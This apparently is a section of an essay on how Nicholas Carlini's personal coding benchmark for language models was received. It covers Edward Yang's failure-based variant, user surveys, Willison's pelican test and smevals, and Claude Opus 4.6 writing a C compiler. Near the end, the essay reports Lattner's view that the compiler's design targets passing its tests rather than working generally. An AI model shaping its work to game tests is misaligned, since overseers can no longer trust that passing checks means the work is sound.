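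## How did others respond, and what came after?

The benchmark attracted some interest from programmers but very little published criticism. There seems to be no detailed critical review of it, and no academic paper seems to report scores on it, which is what Carlini wanted. His later post "How I Use AI" went viral on the programming forum Hacker News, but the benchmark doesn't appear to have set off a debate there. The closest thing to a public objection came from the Latent Space host who pointed out that people use chat models in long exchanges. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence of approval, because Carlini claimed so little for his tests that there was little to dispute.

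GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star. The benchmark had 780 stars in mid-May 2024, three months after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It had 1,034 by February 2026, according to SourcePulse, a similar site, so about three quarters came in the first three months.

Adkins took up the benchmark within weeks, and in March 2024 turned it into a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code that readers can run. The notebook shows how to test models that users host themselves, using changes by a group called Trelis Research. Adkins started running the whole set on a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, but interrupted it after the model had passed 2 tests out of 32, one of them "hello world". Adkins tells readers that failing a task doesn't mean a model is bad. If so, the 30 failures reveal very little about Mistral 7B.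 Carlini drew his tests from requests he made to much stronger models, so they are poorly suited to telling weak ones apart.

The hosts of Latent Space came closest to Carlini's own purpose when they presented the benchmark as a way to decide whether a new model is worth switching to, much as developers test a software library before adopting it. One host, known as Swyx, liked the idea of collecting tests from a chat history but no longer had much of one, because he now worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. Carlini's method is harder to follow for people who work this way, because it starts from a record of past requests.

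Willison was mainly interested in the notation. In a short post in November 2024, he called it "fascinating" and explained how it works in Python, but left out the scores.

### A benchmark of failures

Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, made the most use of Carlini's code. By April 2025 he was building his own benchmark on top of it, and he called Carlini's an "existence proof" that the approach can work. Unlike Carlini, Yang wanted to test whether changing the standing instructions he gives his coding tools made any difference.

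Yang adds only tasks that a leading model has failed, which keeps out the easy ones. Tasks that are far too hard rarely get in, because he thought a model should be able to do each one when he asked. The failure also makes the test easier to write. He already has a wrong answer and knows what is wrong with it, so he only has to turn that into a check, and he can ask a model to write the code. He then looks for a model or prompt wording that passes, partly to make sure the check works.

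One of Yang's tasks involves asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. He wanted to turn a recording into a series of plain-text frames, but the only tool he could find, agg, made animated GIFs. He gave a model agg's source code and asked for a version that wrote text instead. The result didn't quite match the original, because agg groups screen changes before it emits a frame, and the model's version grouped them differently. When Yang explained the grouping in the prompt, the model got it right. He left the explanation out of the task because he didn't think he should have to give one.

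The rule can heavily bias the benchmark against the model its author usually uses. Suppose two models can each do 80 out of 100 everyday tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the author uses the first model and collects the 20 tasks it failed, the second model will pass about 16 of them, while the first will pass only the few it had failed by bad luck. The second model will look far better, though the two are equally good. The bias shrinks if the author switches between models and keeps adding failures from each.

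This matters less for Yang's purpose of comparing two sets of instructions for the same model. But a collection of failures can't show whether a change has broken something that used to work. A new model might solve half of Yang's tasks and get worse at ten things he asks for every day, and his score would still go up. A few tasks that the old model handled well would reveal the decline. Carlini's benchmark has plenty of them, though running it also takes time and money for tests that every leading model passes.

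Yang's rule also fits badly with Carlini's view that a pass reveals more than a failure. If failures often come from unclear questions, a benchmark made up only of tasks that models fail will accumulate such questions. The asciinema task is arguably one of them, since the model succeeded as soon as Yang told it what he wanted. Yang's search for a wording that passes shows that a task is possible, but not that the original request was clear. He also suggests making a task harder, once models can do it, by leaving information out of the prompt. In the asciinema task, he could remove the source code of agg. A pass would then be more impressive, but the task would no longer be something he had needed to ask.

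### Saving the codebase or the conversation

Yang mostly uses models to change existing projects. Carlini mostly left out such tasks, which a single prompt and answer can't reproduce. Yang proposed two ways to include them and had started to adapt Carlini's software for both.

The first is to save the codebase. Yang would record which version of a project he had when he asked for a new feature. To test another model, he would restore that version, along with the software environment needed to run the modified code. He would then repeat the request and let the model and its coding tool do the whole job. This is close to real use, but it takes a lot of setup, and Yang would still have to write a check for every feature.

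The second is to save the conversation up to the point where the model made its mistake, and then ask for the next reply. If the conversation is mostly files the tool has read, the test needs the project itself only if it has to run the code. This works best for faults that a program can find just by reading the code. Yang's example is a model that keeps wrapping Python code in `try` and `except` blocks that hide errors. He could save several conversations where this happened and check whether new instructions stop it.

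A saved conversation is less useful for comparing models because it contains one model's earlier replies, and a different model might have replied differently and never reached that point. Yang therefore expects such tests to work best for comparing instructions. The tests also require a coding tool that shows the full prompt it sends, which he says rules out most popular closed-source editors. Swyx would have had the same problem with Cursor if it hides its prompts.

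### Did many people write their own?

Carlini hoped that one user in a thousand would write a benchmark. Yang similarly imagined a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks" where people could pick the problems relevant to their work. Nobody seems to have counted how many personal benchmarks exist. Ecosyste.ms recorded 56 forks, or personal copies, of Carlini's project in May 2024, but that is a poor measure, since many people copy a project without adding anything and others write tests without copying it.

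Informal testing of language models is common, at least among enthusiasts. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media, nearly all of them technical and most of them daily users of AI. They found that 82% had tested models with their own prompts, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side, and 83% wanted tools to make this more structured or automatic. Carlini had such users in mind, and two years after his post most of them apparently still lacked a convenient tool. The sample is too small and specialised to support conclusions about users in general.

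The survey also suggests why people keep testing by hand. Almost all respondents judged answers by whether they were correct, but 59% also looked at clarity and 41% at how well an answer fitted the way they work. Carlini's tests mostly don't measure either. Itzhak and colleagues tried to automate these judgements with a program that rewrites standard coding problems to suit a described user and has other models judge the answers from that user's point of view. When the user was a beginner, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller OpenAI model in 3% of cases on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. The judges may have caused some of this change, because a small comparison with human opinions on the rewritten problems was inconclusive. The method saves the user the work of writing tests, but it gives up what Carlini valued most about his, that he had really asked the questions.

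The case for personal benchmarks would be stronger if people who use the same models ranked them differently. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this with 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They compared each person's ranking with the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.43 with one common method of turning votes into ranks and 0.04 with another. They conclude that most people's preferences differ greatly from the average. But the users had asked only 59 distinct questions each on average, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. Rankings from so few votes would disagree with the overall order even if everyone had the same taste, and the large gap between the two methods' results is another reason for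 caution.

The best-known personal test of recent years is probably Willison's, which is much simpler than Carlini's. He asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code, and posts the result. His test inspired Tom Gally to write 30 similar prompts, such as a sloth steering an excavator, and run them on nine models. It also became so well known that people suspected developers of training models for it. In July 2026 Dylan Castillo tested this by having seven models draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times each. He found no sign that the models drew pelicans on bicycles better than would be expected from their drawings of pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles. This is mildly reassuring for Carlini, whose tests are far more obscure, though it covers only one prompt and one group of models.

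In July 2026 Willison also released a general tool, smevals. He developed it with the research lab Prime Radiant and described it as his third attempt at a system for such tests. He doesn't mention Carlini in the announcement, and there is no evidence that Carlini's benchmark inspired the tool. Carlini puts the prompt and the check in one chain, but smevals records the model's answers first and grades them separately. An author who finds a faulty check can therefore correct it and regrade the old answers without paying for new ones.

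In his instructions for smevals, Willison first tells users to have a coding agent, a model that can write and run code by itself, read the manual and build the tests. Yang had called writing the test the laborious part, so giving that work to an agent removes much of the obstacle to Carlini's hope. Users still have to read the checks, since an agent can write a careless string search as easily as a person can. In *You should benchmark LLMs*, 15june welcomed another recent option, a free service on the data-science site Kaggle that lets users create their own evaluations.

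### From small requests to a compiler

Carlini's own testing moved towards much larger tasks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, tests whether models can break published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine-learning system. An agent broke 75% of the defences presented in a tidy format, like a security exercise, but only 13% of those in real research code, where the relevant part may be surrounded by a thousand irrelevant lines. This gap supports Carlini's earlier complaint about homework questions. The paper argues that benchmarks should match real applications as closely as possible.

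By early 2026, everyday requests were also becoming a poor way to distinguish the best models. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day that February, Willison had trouble finding tasks that the new models could do and the previous ones could not. He thought the most convincing evidence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was Carlini's account of the C compiler the model had written. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly reported in November 2026 that models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

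Carlini had used the task of writing a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust as a benchmark for the whole Claude 4 series. The compiler had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produce code for several kinds of processor. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project.

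The 16 copies of Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own container without internet access. Whenever a copy finished a session, the software started another. A copy claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well until they tried to compile the Linux kernel, when all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, so different copies could work on different bugs.

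The $20,000 project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced a compiler with 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, passed 99% of most compiler test suites, and could compile the database SQLite and the video game Doom. But it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes, well over the 32-kilobyte limit. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced with every optimisation switched on were less efficient than those GCC produced with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

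Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He found nothing new in its design, and thought several choices were aimed at passing the tests and would keep the compiler from generalising well beyond them. Carlini himself had warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. Lattner also considers it clear that the model had trained on the code of existing compilers. In 2024 Carlini said he didn't care whether an answer came from memory. It matters more for the compiler, because he wants to learn what models will be able to do next, and few projects have as many public examples to learn from.

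The compiler project breaks several of the rules Carlini had set for his small tests. He had told contributors not to try a test on models while writing it, but he kept revising the compiler's tests as he watched Claude make mistakes. He had refused to spend effort on prompts, but now he designed the whole environment around Claude's habits. For instance, he kept error messages short so they wouldn't distract Claude, and added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests because it would otherwise spend hours on them. These were sensible ways to find the most a model can do, but they make comparisons harder, and Carlini doesn't say how much of this help the earlier Claude models had. A single project at this price also doesn't show how much the result would vary on a second attempt, or which model will best explain an error message.

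Carlini also now works for Anthropic, whose models he was testing, and the company published his account on its engineering blog the day it released Opus 4.6. He compared only Claude models, so we can't tell from the project whether a competitor's model would have done better. But he listed the compiler's faults and published its code with the full history, which allowed Lattner to examine it.
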